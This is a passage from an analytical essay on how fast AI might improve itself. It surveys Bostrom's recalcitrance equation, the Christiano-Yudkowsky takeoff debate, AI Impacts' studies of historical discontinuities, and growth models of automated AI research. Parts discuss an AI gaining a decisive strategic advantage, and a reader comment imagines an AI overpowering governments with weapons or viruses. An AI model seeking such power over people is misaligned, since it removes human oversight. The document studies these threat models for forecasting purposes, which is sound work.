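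Bostrom expected recalcitrance to depend on the method. Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on the book, summarises his estimates in *Superintelligence 6*. Better nutrition and public health run into steeply diminishing returns, and organisations are hard to improve, since enormous effort makes the world only a couple of per cent more productive each year. AI might be much easier to improve. A project could buy more hardware, let the AI read everything people have written, or find one last insight that makes the other parts work. Bostrom also expected optimisation power to rise, at first because success would attract money and researchers, and later because the AI would do more of the work itself. He called the point where the AI does most of that work the crossover.

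Grace uses Google to show how hard the crossover is to reach. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working time on searches. They save 0.05% of their time, so their next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. Even an instant search engine would save them only 0.5%. Improvements to a product noticeably speed up its further development only if the product does a large share of its makers' work.

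Growth after the crossover depends on how recalcitrance changes. Suppose the AI does all the work of improving itself, so that optimisation power equals its intelligence, I, which starts at 1. Let recalcitrance also be 1, so an AI working at its starting level would need a year to add as much intelligence as it began with.

If recalcitrance stays at 1, then dI/dt = I, and intelligence grows exponentially. It reaches 2.7 after one year and 7.4 after two, doubles about every eight months, and passes 1,000 after nearly seven years. If recalcitrance instead rises in proportion to intelligence, an AI that is twice as able faces a problem twice as hard. The two effects cancel, so dI/dt = 1, and the AI adds one unit every year. It reaches 3 after two years and 1,000 after 999. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017) derived the general form of both results and noted that Bostrom gave no units for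 any of the three quantities.

Recalcitrance has no units, so its starting value can be chosen freely. If it starts at 0.01 rather than 1, the AI gains its first unit of intelligence in under four days instead of a year.

| As intelligence grows, recalcitrance | Time to a thousandfold gain, starting at 1 | Time to a thousandfold gain, starting at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| rises in proportion | 999 years | 10 years |
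| stays constant | 6.9 years | 25 days |
| falls in proportion | just under 1 year | 3.6 days |

Bostrom's worked example belongs in the bottom row, because he let recalcitrance fall as intelligence grew. By Thorstad's account, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. This assumes that human researchers keep up a constant effort, and that the AI at first contributes as much as they do, then proportionally more as it improves. Bostrom justified the falling recalcitrance by supposing that AI had been doubling in capacity every eighteen months under roughly constant effort, in line with Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Thorstad objects that the research effort behind each doubling of chip capacity had grown eighteenfold since 1971, and that computers' intelligence does not grow in proportion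 to chip capacity.

### Three speeds and the leader's head start

Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. He thought a slow takeoff was possible but less likely than a fast or moderate one. His example takes eighteen months, so it is moderate. A takeoff of three weeks falls between his fast and moderate categories. Cotton-Barratt and Ord count takeoffs of days, weeks or months as fast.

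The length of the takeoff mattered to Bostrom because it would affect whether the leading project gained a decisive strategic advantage. A takeoff of days, as in Yudkowsky's scenario, would probably leave the leader without rivals, while a takeoff of decades would give rivals time to catch up. In between, the outcome would depend on the size of the lead. He expected leads like those between the countries that developed nuclear weapons or rockets, which were often years long. *The polarity problem*, a later draft on whether one AI would dominate, also starts by comparing how quickly the first AI gains power with how long the second takes to appear.

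A six-month head start can be overwhelming or nearly worthless, depending on the shape of the growth curve as well as its length. On Bostrom's eighteen-month curve, when the leader has become a thousand times as intelligent as it was at the start, a rival six months behind has not yet quadrupled its intelligence. A rival only one month behind has reached about 25 times its starting level. With constant recalcitrance of 1, a leader with a six-month head start is always about 1.6 times as intelligent as its rival. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the relative lead shrinks, and after ten years the two are at 11 and 10.5 times their starting levels. All these figures assume that the rival learns nothing from the leader, the assumption Hanson had attacked in 2008.

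### Whether the equation predicts a speed

Grace calls the equation "true by definition". It fits a takeoff of three weeks as well as one of three centuries, so any prediction has to come from further claims about effort and difficulty. *Superintelligence 6* lists the claims that Bostrom's argument needs, including some he does not state. One is that progress before the crossover will be fast enough either to explode by itself or to bring the crossover close. Another is that recalcitrance will not grow much between the crossover and superintelligence. Grace considers the case for a faster takeoff weak but does not claim that the conclusion is false. She observes that many projects attract more money and talent without going on to rival the rest of the world in producing what they need.

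She also doubted that AI would find large unused resources when it reached human level. An AI that can read very fast would presumably have read most of the internet on the way to becoming that capable. One reader suggested that a weaker AI might be unable to read at all, but conceded that the sudden ability to read would then need explaining. Developers have since trained language models on much of the public internet while the models were still well below human level at research, as one would expect from Grace's objection.

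Benthall tried to settle the matter by asking how hard it is to improve at prediction, which he considered essential to intelligence. An agent can calculate more accurately, calculate faster, start from better assumptions or gather more data. Its calculations can be at most perfectly accurate and as fast as the hardware allows. Better assumptions cannot come from thought alone, in his model, and data has to come from the outside world. He concluded that an agent could not increase its ability explosively merely by modifying itself. A reply in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, an online discussion of the paper, points out that this conclusion requires recalcitrance to increase at least in proportion to intelligence, not just to be high. As the table above shows, high but constant recalcitrance only stretches exponential growth over a longer time. Benthall's limits show that improvement must stop somewhere,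 but not whether it stops just above the human level or far beyond it.

James Fodor's *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* (2018) argues that Bostrom's reasoning is circular. Bostrom had suggested, for example, that one lagging component might hold back an entire AI, which would leap ahead once that component was good enough. Fodor replied that the leap takes days only if the component itself improves within days, which is what Bostrom needed to prove. Bostrom had also argued that the gap between a dull person and Einstein is tiny on the full scale of possible minds. Fodor answered that the size of the gap doesn't show how long an AI would take to cross it unless one knows how fast the AI improves. A commenter objected that smaller gaps should at least tend to take less time to cross, which is fair, but that could be as true over decades as over days.

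The charge of circularity fits these two arguments better than some of the others. Fodor found Bostrom's idea that AI might lack only a single insight implausible after sixty years of slow and steady progress, though a commenter disputed that the progress had been steady. Fodor also rejected a sudden leap from extra hardware, because anyone with a promising AI would already be running it on nearly the best machines available. Better evidence could settle these factual disagreements.

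Fodor also gave reasons to expect delay. Many algorithms do not run much faster on more processors until someone works out how to divide them into parallel steps, which would lengthen improvement time. Takeover time would be longer because new technology needs physical experiments, and an AI that wanted to overpower governments would need factories, energy and raw materials, as well as permits while it still had to obey the law. In the comments, one reader imagined tiny machines that double in number every 100 seconds, extract uranium from the sea and produce a million nuclear missiles in about two hours. Another replied that a litre of seawater holds only about three micrograms of uranium, and less than 1% of that is the isotope that bombs need. At 40 kilograms of that isotope per bomb, a million bombs would take roughly half the water in the Mediterranean. The first reader conceded the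 point about uranium and suggested lethal viruses instead.

Hanson reviewed the book when it came out, and *Superintelligence 6* notes that he again doubted whether one project could quickly match the world's capacity. He granted that better software helps people write better software. But if it helps everyone about equally, the project gains no ground on the others, and if the project hides its work so that others can't copy it, it gives up the income from selling that work. He thought intelligence was a name for having many good mental tools, so there was no single thing a project could improve to increase it. He compared the scenario to someone in the year 1000 who hears that industry is coming and pictures a lone blacksmith forging it and waving it about in the town square.

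Bostrom's equation does not address this objection, because it describes a single system and has no term for the rest of the world. A reply would have to identify something that the leading project can use and its rivals cannot. Hanson thought a sudden gain was more plausible for software copies of human brains. A copy that almost works is of little use, so its developers might have nothing to sell until it could do a person's job.

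## 2015 to 2021: the case for gradual change

In February 2018 Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, published *Takeoff speeds*, an essay that became the standard case for gradual change. He agreed with Yudkowsky more than Hanson did, since he expected AI to speed up its own development and to transform the world within a few years of becoming very powerful. He disagreed about the years just before that. In Yudkowsky's scenario, AI has fairly modest effects until one project crosses the threshold. Christiano thought that before anyone had an AI able to transform the world, somebody would have a slightly worse one that was already radically changing the economy.

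### A slightly worse AI first

The argument is that a worse version of a technology usually comes first because it is easier to build than a better one, and that a slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would have almost as large an effect.

Most of the dispute concerns the second step, which Christiano defended by pointing to incentives. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued over the essay in an online chat, including its example of a company that can raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world. Christiano wrote that six months earlier, somebody could have raised half as much to train an AI that would "merely radically transform the world", and could have collected six months of absurd profits. Similarly, if the final AI would give its owner an overwhelming military advantage, a cheaper and earlier one would give a large advantage, which its owner could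 use against the later project.

He reasoned in the same way that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. At some point AI will make the whole field of AI research move twice as fast, even after accounting for every bottleneck. The next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If the times keep halving, 6 + 3 + 1½ + ... adds up to 12 months. This is Yudkowsky's series from 1996 with a shorter first term, so Christiano's gradual takeoff also ends in an explosion. But by the time research is running at 32 times its original speed, with 23 days left, people have had more than eleven months since the first doubling to notice.

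Christiano saw no way for an AI to skip the earlier part of the series. If a prototype could "foom" in a day, he argued, then some years earlier there was a system that could have done so in a month, and that system would have taken off first. This argument holds if the speed of self-improvement rises smoothly with ability, which believers in a sharp threshold deny. He would also expect a sudden takeoff if people refused to use AI in AI research for reasons unrelated to its ability and then changed their minds, because years of unused progress could arrive at once. Overall, he put the chance of a fast takeoff at about 30%.

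### The output test

Christiano defined a takeoff as slow if world economic output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. The four years must end before that year begins, because otherwise any four-year period containing it would qualify. He added a parallel condition that output would double over eight years before it first doubled over two.

| Output doubles in | Constant growth rate needed |
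|---|---|
| 23 years | 3% a year, near the rate when Christiano wrote |
| 8 years | 9% a year |
| 4 years | 19% a year |
| 2 years | 41% a year |
| 1 year | 100% a year |

Suppose the world economy grows by 12%, 16%, 22% and 30% in four successive years. It slightly more than doubles over those four years, so if it doubles again in the fifth year, takeoff was slow. If it instead grows by 4%, 5%, 6% and 8% and then doubles in the fifth year, takeoff was fast, because the first four years added only 25%.

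Growth of 19% a year would be far faster than any the world economy has experienced. Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be very fast by ordinary standards, and Bostrom would have called it moderate.

Christiano also stressed that a slower takeoff means larger effects earlier. Suppose superintelligence arrives in 2040 either way. In a slow takeoff, as he defines it, the economy might double between 2034 and 2038, and the extraordinary change would be obvious by 2036, whereas in a fast takeoff 2036 would look much like the years before it. A slow takeoff therefore doesn't imply that there is no hurry.

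Yudkowsky called this framing disingenuous because superintelligence arrives at different dates on the two views. People who expect slow takeoff usually also expect AI's great effects to come later than people who expect fast takeoff do. He drew the slow curve starting to rise shortly before the fast curve peaks and reaching its own peak afterwards. He is right that the comparison depends on holding the end date fixed. Even without a fixed date, Christiano's view still implies that enormous economic effects would come before superintelligence and that governments would get to see them.

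That order affects what people worried about AI should do. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that in a fast takeoff, the first team to build such an AI has complete control over the process, so a careful team could do everything right without lobbying any government. The slower the takeoff, the more useful it is to build the capacity to steer governments and companies, and the less important it is to get every technical detail right in advance.

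### Sudden jumps in older technologies

Christiano thought history supported his view, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. Katja Grace and her colleagues at the research group AI Impacts looked for other exceptions. They began publishing on the question in 2015 and finished most of the work in 2020.

In *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), AI Impacts listed inventions that it or others suspected of causing sudden progress, chose a measure for each and collected historical data. It expressed each jump as the number of years by which progress had run ahead of its earlier trend. For example, if a measure stood at 600 and had been rising by 2 units a year, an invention might take it to 800 five years later. Those 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts called jumps of 10 to 100 years moderate and longer ones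 large. It also judged whether the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new point was not a plausible continuation of it.

AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas. Twenty of the trends contained a jump equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, and 15 contained one equal to at least a hundred. But the earlier data for many of these was very patchy. It found only ten events that produced a jump of more than a century from a clear earlier trend. Because AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to jump, it treats its counts as a loose upper limit on how often similar technologies jump.

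*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes ten discontinuities: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the intercontinental missile, and a ceramic that superconducts at more than 90 degrees above absolute zero.

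Several of them had little effect on the world. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its holds, and it lost money for years. The Paris Gun could fire a shell 25 miles into the air, when the previous record Grace knew of was about one mile, but it wasn't accurate enough to hit anything smaller than a city. The first telegraph cable took 16 hours to transmit 98 words, so a ship was faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. The cable failed after about a month.

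The size of a jump also depends heavily on the curve drawn through the earlier data. If ships had been growing exponentially, the *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time. But warships had been growing along a steeper curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s, and by that curve the ship was only 11 to 13 years early. Ships did not keep to that curve after the *Great Eastern*, and by many measures nobody built a larger one for forty years.

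The Atlantic flight is the most useful case for thinking about AI because it shows how smooth progress can produce a sudden jump. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of a record-setting liner a few years later. If it had been able to cross the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships, too little to count as a jump. But it could fly only hundreds of feet, and the crossing needs a range of about 1,600 miles. By the time aeroplanes had that range, in 1919, they were also about four times as fast as the best liner, so the speed record for crossing the Atlantic jumped in one day. An AI that improves steadily at most things but lacks one essential skill could make a similar jump when it acquires that skill. Anyone plotting the speed and range of aeroplanes before 1919 could have predicted the jump in the record,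 which is some reassurance about AI if people know which skill is missing.

### What nuclear weapons show

Nuclear weapons were by far the most consequential of the ten. Over about a thousand years, chemists had raised the power of explosives, weight for weight, from roughly half that of TNT to twice as much as TNT. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) reports that the best explosive was 4,500 times as powerful as TNT in 1945 and 5 million times as powerful by 1960. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that the first jump equaled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

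The bomb was much less clearly a jump in destruction per dollar. The project that built it cost around $23 billion in 2018 money. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* estimates that, with that cost included, the bombs made during the war cost about as much per death as firebombing, and that they became ten times cheaper than firebombing only around 1950, when the stockpile had passed a hundred. So even the best example of a sudden technology, though sudden in one respect, took about five years to bring a large gain in destruction per dollar.

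Nuclear weapons also took years to develop. According to AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, most physicists came to believe they were possible around 1939, and the first bombs were ready six years later. The jump of 7,000 years reflects a very slow old trend and a very high new point, but does not measure how long the transition took. Estimating the odds of takeover within three weeks from the AI Impacts counts would need a further argument about elapsed time, which the study does not supply.

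Grace points out that Yudkowsky's own nuclear analogy was about the chain reaction inside a single atomic pile. Such a reaction can take off whether or not the technology as a whole jumps ahead of its trend, so the history of explosives is not evidence for or against the analogy.

### Why AI might be different

In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts examines eleven arguments that AI is unusually prone to large jumps, which are rare in general. It finds none of them convincing but regards the question as open.

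One argument for sudden change is that software is easy to copy, so a developer with one human-level AI can run a great many. AI Impacts replies that a new audio player is also easy to copy, yet it spreads to millions of machines without any great upheaval because a slightly worse player was already on all of them. Copying can magnify a jump that has some other cause, but it cannot create one. The reply is sound, but whether copying AI would cause an upheaval then depends on whether a slightly worse AI was already running on those machines.

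Another argument is that intelligence may come down to one simple idea, so whoever finds it gets everything at once. AI Impacts answers that people have invented many simple things, yet jumps are rare. It also replies that feedback loops are common, but very few become fast enough and last long enough to dominate the world. These replies are fair starting points, but a specific model of how AI improves AI would need a detailed answer. The group says that a quantitative model predicting very fast growth could change its mind.

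Abilities might also become much more valuable once they pass a threshold, as a slightly better boat may be the first to reach the next island. AI Impacts responds with an economic argument. Suppose that guns became a hundred times as useful once their bullets exceeded 500 metres a second, and that existing guns managed only 100. Manufacturers would spend more and more to reach 500, until the faster gun cost nearly a hundred times as much to make. Bullet speed would jump, but value for money would hardly change. The atomic bomb fits this pattern rather well. But the argument depends on manufacturers knowing where the threshold is and being able to raise the money to reach it, and Yudkowsky disputed both assumptions for AI.

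AI Impacts also considers the objection that machines' skills are uneven. By the time a self-driving car can replace a driver in every situation, it may be far better than any human at noticing bicycles. AI Impacts answers that people usually combine new machines with human workers long before the machines replace the workers, as drivers already do with computer navigation. It concedes that this doesn't always work, since a human driver can't make use of a computer's very fast reactions if the computer steers badly.

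### Chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky's main reply in 2021 was that similar technology does not imply similar effects. He asked where he could find the company with 95% of the ideas behind Amazon and a tenth of its market value, or the cryptocurrency released a year before Bitcoin with nearly all the same ideas and a tenth of the transactions. These cases illustrate how far a winner can pull ahead of its rivals, but they are poor examples of sudden change because Amazon and Bitcoin both took many years to become important.

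His comparison between chimpanzees and humans, which he had already used in 2008, is a stronger argument. The two brains share much of their machinery, but humans have reached the Moon and chimpanzees can't get even a tenth of the way there.

Christiano thought this was the best argument for fast takeoff, but he argued that evolution selected for survival and offspring, with the ability to do science as a side effect, so chimpanzees were never selected to be useful for research. AI developers are trying to make useful systems at every stage, so the AI at the corresponding stage would be nothing like a chimpanzee. He expected a quantity to improve smoothly when people are working to improve it, and erratically when they are not.

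Yudkowsky replied that we can learn something about minds from the comparison, whatever evolution was selecting for. A brain selected for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans could also build nuclear power stations, and evolution produced it from an ape's brain by adding a fairly small number of genes. He argued that a small change of design can therefore open up a huge range of abilities at once, and that an engineer might stumble on such a change as well. He accused Christiano of arguing from ignorance by concluding that the curve will be smooth just because the circumstances differ.

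Human evolution does show that such a step exists among possible designs, and Christiano's answer doesn't change that. But evolution doesn't show that engineers will reach the step all at once, or that they will have nothing valuable before it. Yudkowsky allowed that systems trained on huge collections of data, such as OpenAI's language model GPT-3, might follow a smoother path than evolution did, because they learn shallow patterns across many domains at once. He estimated the timetable for AI by scaling down the human one. By his count, humans took 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their mental tools to building AI. He treated this as an eyeblink for evolution and translated it into a month or less for AI. His estimate is so short almost entirely because of that conversion, which is a guess about how much faster AI development runs than evolution.

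He also argued for a sharp change by returning to the nuclear pile, where a reaction at k = 0.999 behaves very differently from one at k = 1.001, however small the difference looks. That is true over a long enough run, but at k = 1.001 a reaction takes 693 generations to double. This is just over a minute if a generation lasts a tenth of a second, as it did in Fermi's pile, but 58 years if a generation is an AI that takes a month to train.

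### AlphaGo and the unlikely prototype

Yudkowsky's favourite recent evidence came from Go. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players years earlier than many experts had expected. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned by playing against itself, without any human games, and surpassed the earlier version within days. Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo had broken the trend in playing strength even though it added only a little to existing AI techniques. He counted this against Hanson's view, and said that events since their debate had been more extreme than even he had predicted.

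Christiano attributed the jump in Go to spending. Before DeepMind, very small teams wrote the best Go programs, and one was mostly the work of a single programmer. DeepMind was a large laboratory and spent far more. Christiano guessed that playing strength would look fairly smooth if plotted against research spending, and he estimated the jump at a few years' worth of progress. In a follow-up conversation with Cotra and Yudkowsky, he asked whether neural networks had noticeably changed the trend in the strength of the best chess engines. AI Impacts' chess data, which run from 1984 to 2018, show no jump equal to ten or more years of progress.

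If spending explains AlphaGo's rapid progress, a similar jump can happen only in areas where nobody has yet spent much. Christiano expected the world to have invested trillions of dollars in AI research by the time advanced AI arrived, so no newcomer could pull ahead as DeepMind had. He said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if total spending rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion within one year.

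Yudkowsky doubted that most of the money would go to the approach that turned out to matter. His examples were the Wright brothers, whose work was a tiny part of spending on transport, and the first atomic pile, a tiny part of military research. Firms had invested billions in better software before AlphaGo, but no other team of about 15 people with a large company's computers was building the same thing. Christiano's forecast requires that nobody spend $1 billion on the decisive approach to AI before someone else has spent $100 million on it. Yudkowsky thought this described a world without secrets, where everyone already knows which approach will work.

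Yudkowsky asked Christiano how Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, could charge ten times what its chips cost if competition worked as well as Christiano believed. Christiano answered that the market had been too small for rivals to bother with, and predicted that the lead would not last and that Nvidia would do worse than other companies exposed to AI. But Nvidia kept its lead through the boom that followed and became one of the most valuable companies in the world. A leader can evidently stay ahead for years even when rivals have strong reasons to catch up. However, Nvidia's commercial lead in a market with many customers is very different from a lead based on a secret prototype.

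### Regulation and flat output

Christiano also argued that if an AI could end the world out of nowhere, products worth $100 billion a year should sometimes come out of nowhere too, and they don't.

Yudkowsky's explanation was regulation. Scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, he said, and the rest of the delay was getting permission to sell it, so an AI that designed one in an hour would change nothing. He argued that the cost of aeroplanes and medical technology is mostly regulatory, and that in many places building houses is illegal for people and AIs alike. On this account, greater intelligence brings no economic gain until it is enough to get around the authorities altogether. He expected output to keep growing at around 5% a year until an AI killed everyone within seconds. In his example, a company's technology could also produce a true self-driving car, but the world would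 end a few years before regulators would have approved it.

Christiano thought it unlikely that every country would hold back in this way. He listed things people could build in large numbers with AI's help, including factories, solar panels, robots, mining equipment and computers. He also argued that AI could earn a few hundred billion dollars a year just by taking over existing spending on technology research. By the end of the conversation, he said he had mainly revised his view of what Yudkowsky was predicting. He now understood Yudkowsky to mean that a company might come from nowhere with an AI that could end the world, but not with one that earned a great deal of money.

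If regulators hold back AI's economic effects, the output test cannot distinguish Yudkowsky's scenario from a world in which AI is simply not very powerful, because years of ordinary growth fit both. The test could support Christiano's forecast in advance, since Yudkowsky agreed that growth of 10% a year, clearly due to AI, would look like the beginning of that forecast coming true. But it could support Yudkowsky's view only when it is too late to matter. Christiano complained about this, and told Yudkowsky that he could not claim past events as victories without saying beforehand what he expected.

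Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to find something to bet on. Christiano predicted that Codex, OpenAI's new programming assistant, would soon earn under $10 million a year and then double its income annually. Yudkowsky was willing to take the other side if it meant "literally anything else but that", but neither could turn this into a fair bet. Income depends on competition and on how quickly programmers adopt a tool, so it could grow smoothly even if the tool's ability jumped, or jump because of when new versions were released.

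### The Olympiad forecast

Later in the exchange they did find one precise test. The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for school pupils, with six very hard problems. Christiano gave a probability of 8%, and Yudkowsky at least 16%, that in at least one year from 2022 to 2025 an AI built before the contest would reach gold-medal standard within the contest's time limits.

In July 2025, after the last Olympiad that counted, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced within days of each other that their experimental models had each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold. The Olympiad's graders marked Google DeepMind's answers, while OpenAI had former medallists mark its answers.

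Yudkowsky had the better forecast. Both men had thought the result unlikely, but he gave it a 16% chance and the other man gave it 8%, so the result favours Yudkowsky by two to one. Someone who had thought them equally reliable should now put the chance that Yudkowsky is the more reliable on this kind of question at about 67%, a modest shift from 50%.

The forecast was also about how soon AI would reach a certain level, not how suddenly. Progress towards gold was quick but had visible steps. In 2024 two Google DeepMind systems together scored 28 points, one short of gold, although they needed up to three days for some of the problems. A slightly worse AI did come first, as Christiano's argument requires, but only a year earlier. Two companies then reached the same score in the same week, so on this task neither had the lead that Yudkowsky's scenario gives to a single project. The result is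 a reason to expect AI to gain abilities sooner than Christiano expected in 2021. It is hardly any evidence for a takeoff lasting weeks, because neither model improved itself afterwards, and a six-problem contest with a fixed answer key cannot measure how quickly a model could do so.

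## Since 2021: growth models of AI improving its own software

Yudkowsky and Christiano ended their 2021 exchange without putting a number on how strongly one improvement in AI feeds back into the next, which was their main disagreement. Economists already had an equation that included this number, in a model of economic growth that Charles Jones published in 1995. In his model, researchers produce ideas, and each idea they find leaves harder ones to be found. After 2021, people who study takeoff adapted the model by replacing the researchers with AI. They still have to guess how strong the feedback is, but the model expresses it as a ratio that past research can help them estimate.

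### The equation

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives a common form of the model:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress extra researchers add. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ is below 1, they make less than twice as much, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, E^λ / A^β. If β is 0.5 and the team stays the same size, the software improves half as fast in percentage terms once it is four times as good.

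Human research avoids this slowdown by adding researchers. During the twentieth century, the number of researchers rose exponentially while economic growth stayed roughly constant. In Jones's model, this happens because the extra researchers make up for ideas getting harder to find. Forethought notes that many rival models struggle to explain the pattern.

Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same computers, without any recruitment, so E rises in proportion to A. The software's growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so each improvement speeds up growth if λ is larger than β and slows it if λ is smaller.

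### Why the threshold is r = 1

The ratio λ/β is the returns to software research, r. It is the number of times software quality doubles when the total research ever done doubles. If r is 2, doubling that total makes the software four times as good.

The simplest case, with λ = 1, shows how r sets the pace. For software to double once, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. But twice as many AIs are now doing the work, so

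time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last one = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

If r is 1, the two effects cancel and every doubling takes the same amount of time. Doublings get faster if r is above 1 and slower if it is below 1.

With r = 2, each doubling needs 1.41 times as much work as the last and takes 0.71 times as long. The series 1 + 0.71 + 0.5 + 0.35 + ... adds up to about 3.4, so the explosion lasts about 3.4 times as long as its first doubling. To finish in four weeks, the first doubling would have to take about eight days.

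With r = 0.7, each doubling needs 2.69 times as much work as the one before and takes 1.35 times as long. Forethought calculates that if the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and progress keeps slowing after that. Even so, the software becomes about thirty times as good in a little under a year.

However large r is, each doubling takes at least half as long as the one before, because the workforce only doubles each time. Yudkowsky's 1996 calculation is the limiting case, in which each doubling takes exactly half as long and all of them together take twice as long as the first. A complete explosion in four weeks therefore requires a first doubling of at most two weeks.

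An AI could become dangerous long before the series of doublings ends, so a fixed gain may be a fairer test, such as ten doublings, which would make software about a thousand times as good.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | First doubling needed for a thousandfold gain in four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 13 hours |
| 1 | equally long | 2.8 days |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 4.5 days |
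| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 8.5 days |
| 4 | 0.59 times as long | 11.4 days |

The starting speed matters as much as r does. An AI whose software first doubles in 13 hours achieves a thousandfold gain within four weeks, even though its progress keeps slowing. Forethought gives a milder example, with r = 0.9 and a first doubling that takes three days. Software then doubles about thirty times in the first year, which Forethought equates with five years of progress at today's rate. The second year brings only about a year and a half of progress at that rate.

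The formula also bears on Yudkowsky's 2008 claim that self-improvement should either peter out or explode. Steady exponential growth requires r to be exactly 1, but with r = 0.9 each doubling takes only 8% longer than the last, and with r = 1.1 it takes only 6% less time. Over a thousandfold gain, either value changes the pace by a factor of about two. If r is close to 1, a long stretch of nearly steady growth is therefore possible, and its speed depends on how fast it began. Forethought adds that people might hold r near 1 by restraining research when it seems too fast and easing the restraints when it seems slow. Many countries used a similar approach to keep the spread of COVID near the threshold between growth and decline.

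The formula is simplified. It assumes that AI does all of the research, that nothing waits for a training run or an experiment, and that r stays the same however far the software has come. It also treats better AI as equivalent to more AI and sets λ to 1, a generous value. Suppose instead that doubling the number of AI researchers raises their output by only 41% (λ = 0.5), while r is still 2. Each doubling then takes 0.84 times as long as the last, and the whole series takes 6.3 times as long as the first doubling, instead of 3.4 times. The first doubling must then take about four and a half days for an explosion to happen in four weeks.

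When r is above 1, the formula also predicts infinitely good software within a finite time. That is impossible, so r has to fall at some point. Forethought expects it to fall as software approaches physical limits, but nobody knows how far those limits are above the level of the first fully automated researchers.

### Davidson's model of the years before full automation

The formula starts on the day AI takes over all AI research. Tom Davidson's 2023 report also models the years before that. He called his approach compute-centric because it ties what an AI can do to its effective compute, which is the computing power used in the largest training run multiplied by the efficiency of the software.

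The model is a feedback loop. Investors fund chips, research into better chips, and research into better software, all of which raise effective compute. With more effective compute, developers can train AI that does a larger share of tasks in research and the wider economy. Research then goes faster, output rises, and investors have more to spend.

The most important inputs are two guesses about training. Davidson's central guesses were that training an AI to do every cognitive task would take about 10^36 operations with 2020 algorithms, and that training one to do 20% of those tasks would take about one ten-thousandth as many. He also had to estimate how fast investment grows, the returns to hardware and software research, and how much the tasks that humans still do hold back the rest.

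His median time from 20% to 100% automation was about three years. A 10,000-fold gap in effective compute is just over thirteen doublings, so crossing it in three years requires a doubling every 2.7 months on average. Progress is slower early on because automating the first tasks speeds up research only a little. If a research project needs its tasks in fixed proportions and AI does 20% of them instantly, people can concentrate on the other 80%, and the project runs only 1.25 times as fast. At 90% automation it runs ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times.

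Davidson thought the next step, from full automation to superintelligence, would probably take less than a year. His model therefore supports a takeoff that people could watch for years, followed by a fast finish. The three years depend heavily on the gap of 10,000, which he could not measure directly. If the gap were much smaller, that period would be much shorter.

He used the term "software-only singularity" for the case where r is above 1 and software improves at an accelerating rate on fixed hardware. The debate came to centre on this case because it is the only one that needs no new chip factories.

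### Estimating r from past progress

Researchers can estimate r today because its definition doesn't require AI to do the research. They need to know how fast software has improved and how fast the human effort behind it has grown.

Forethought measured the rate of improvement by how fast the computing power needed to reach a fixed score falls. OpenAI found that training an image-recognition system to a given standard took 44 times less computing power in 2019 than in 2012, so efficiency doubled every 16 months. For language models, the research group Epoch AI estimated that efficiency doubled every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. A rougher analysis found that the cost of running a model of given quality halved every 3.6 months, though cheaper hardware and lower profit margins account for some of that. Forethought settled on a doubling time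 of about six months.

The estimate of r depends heavily on these figures. If research effort doubles every 10 months, about the rate at which OpenAI's staff has grown, and software doubles every 8 months, r is 1.25. With the same growth in research effort, the ends of Epoch AI's confidence interval for software's doubling time give 0.7 and 2, the slowing and exploding cases worked out above, so uncertainty in this one input is enough to leave open whether progress would slow or explode.

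Forethought estimated r at roughly 1 to 4 across several fields. It lowered this to about 0.5 to 2 for AIs working on fixed hardware, because past researchers had a growing supply of computing power. However, these figures include only gains in efficiency. Forethought thinks new abilities have contributed more to AI's usefulness than lower costs have, so r could be higher than these estimates.

The economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026) collected several published estimates and added his own in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The last column of this table applies the formula above to each central estimate, assuming the first doubling takes one month.

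| What the estimate uses | Central r | Range | Length of the whole explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | 3.6 months |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | 7.5 months |
| Mainly the cost of running language models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 23 months |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | no explosion |

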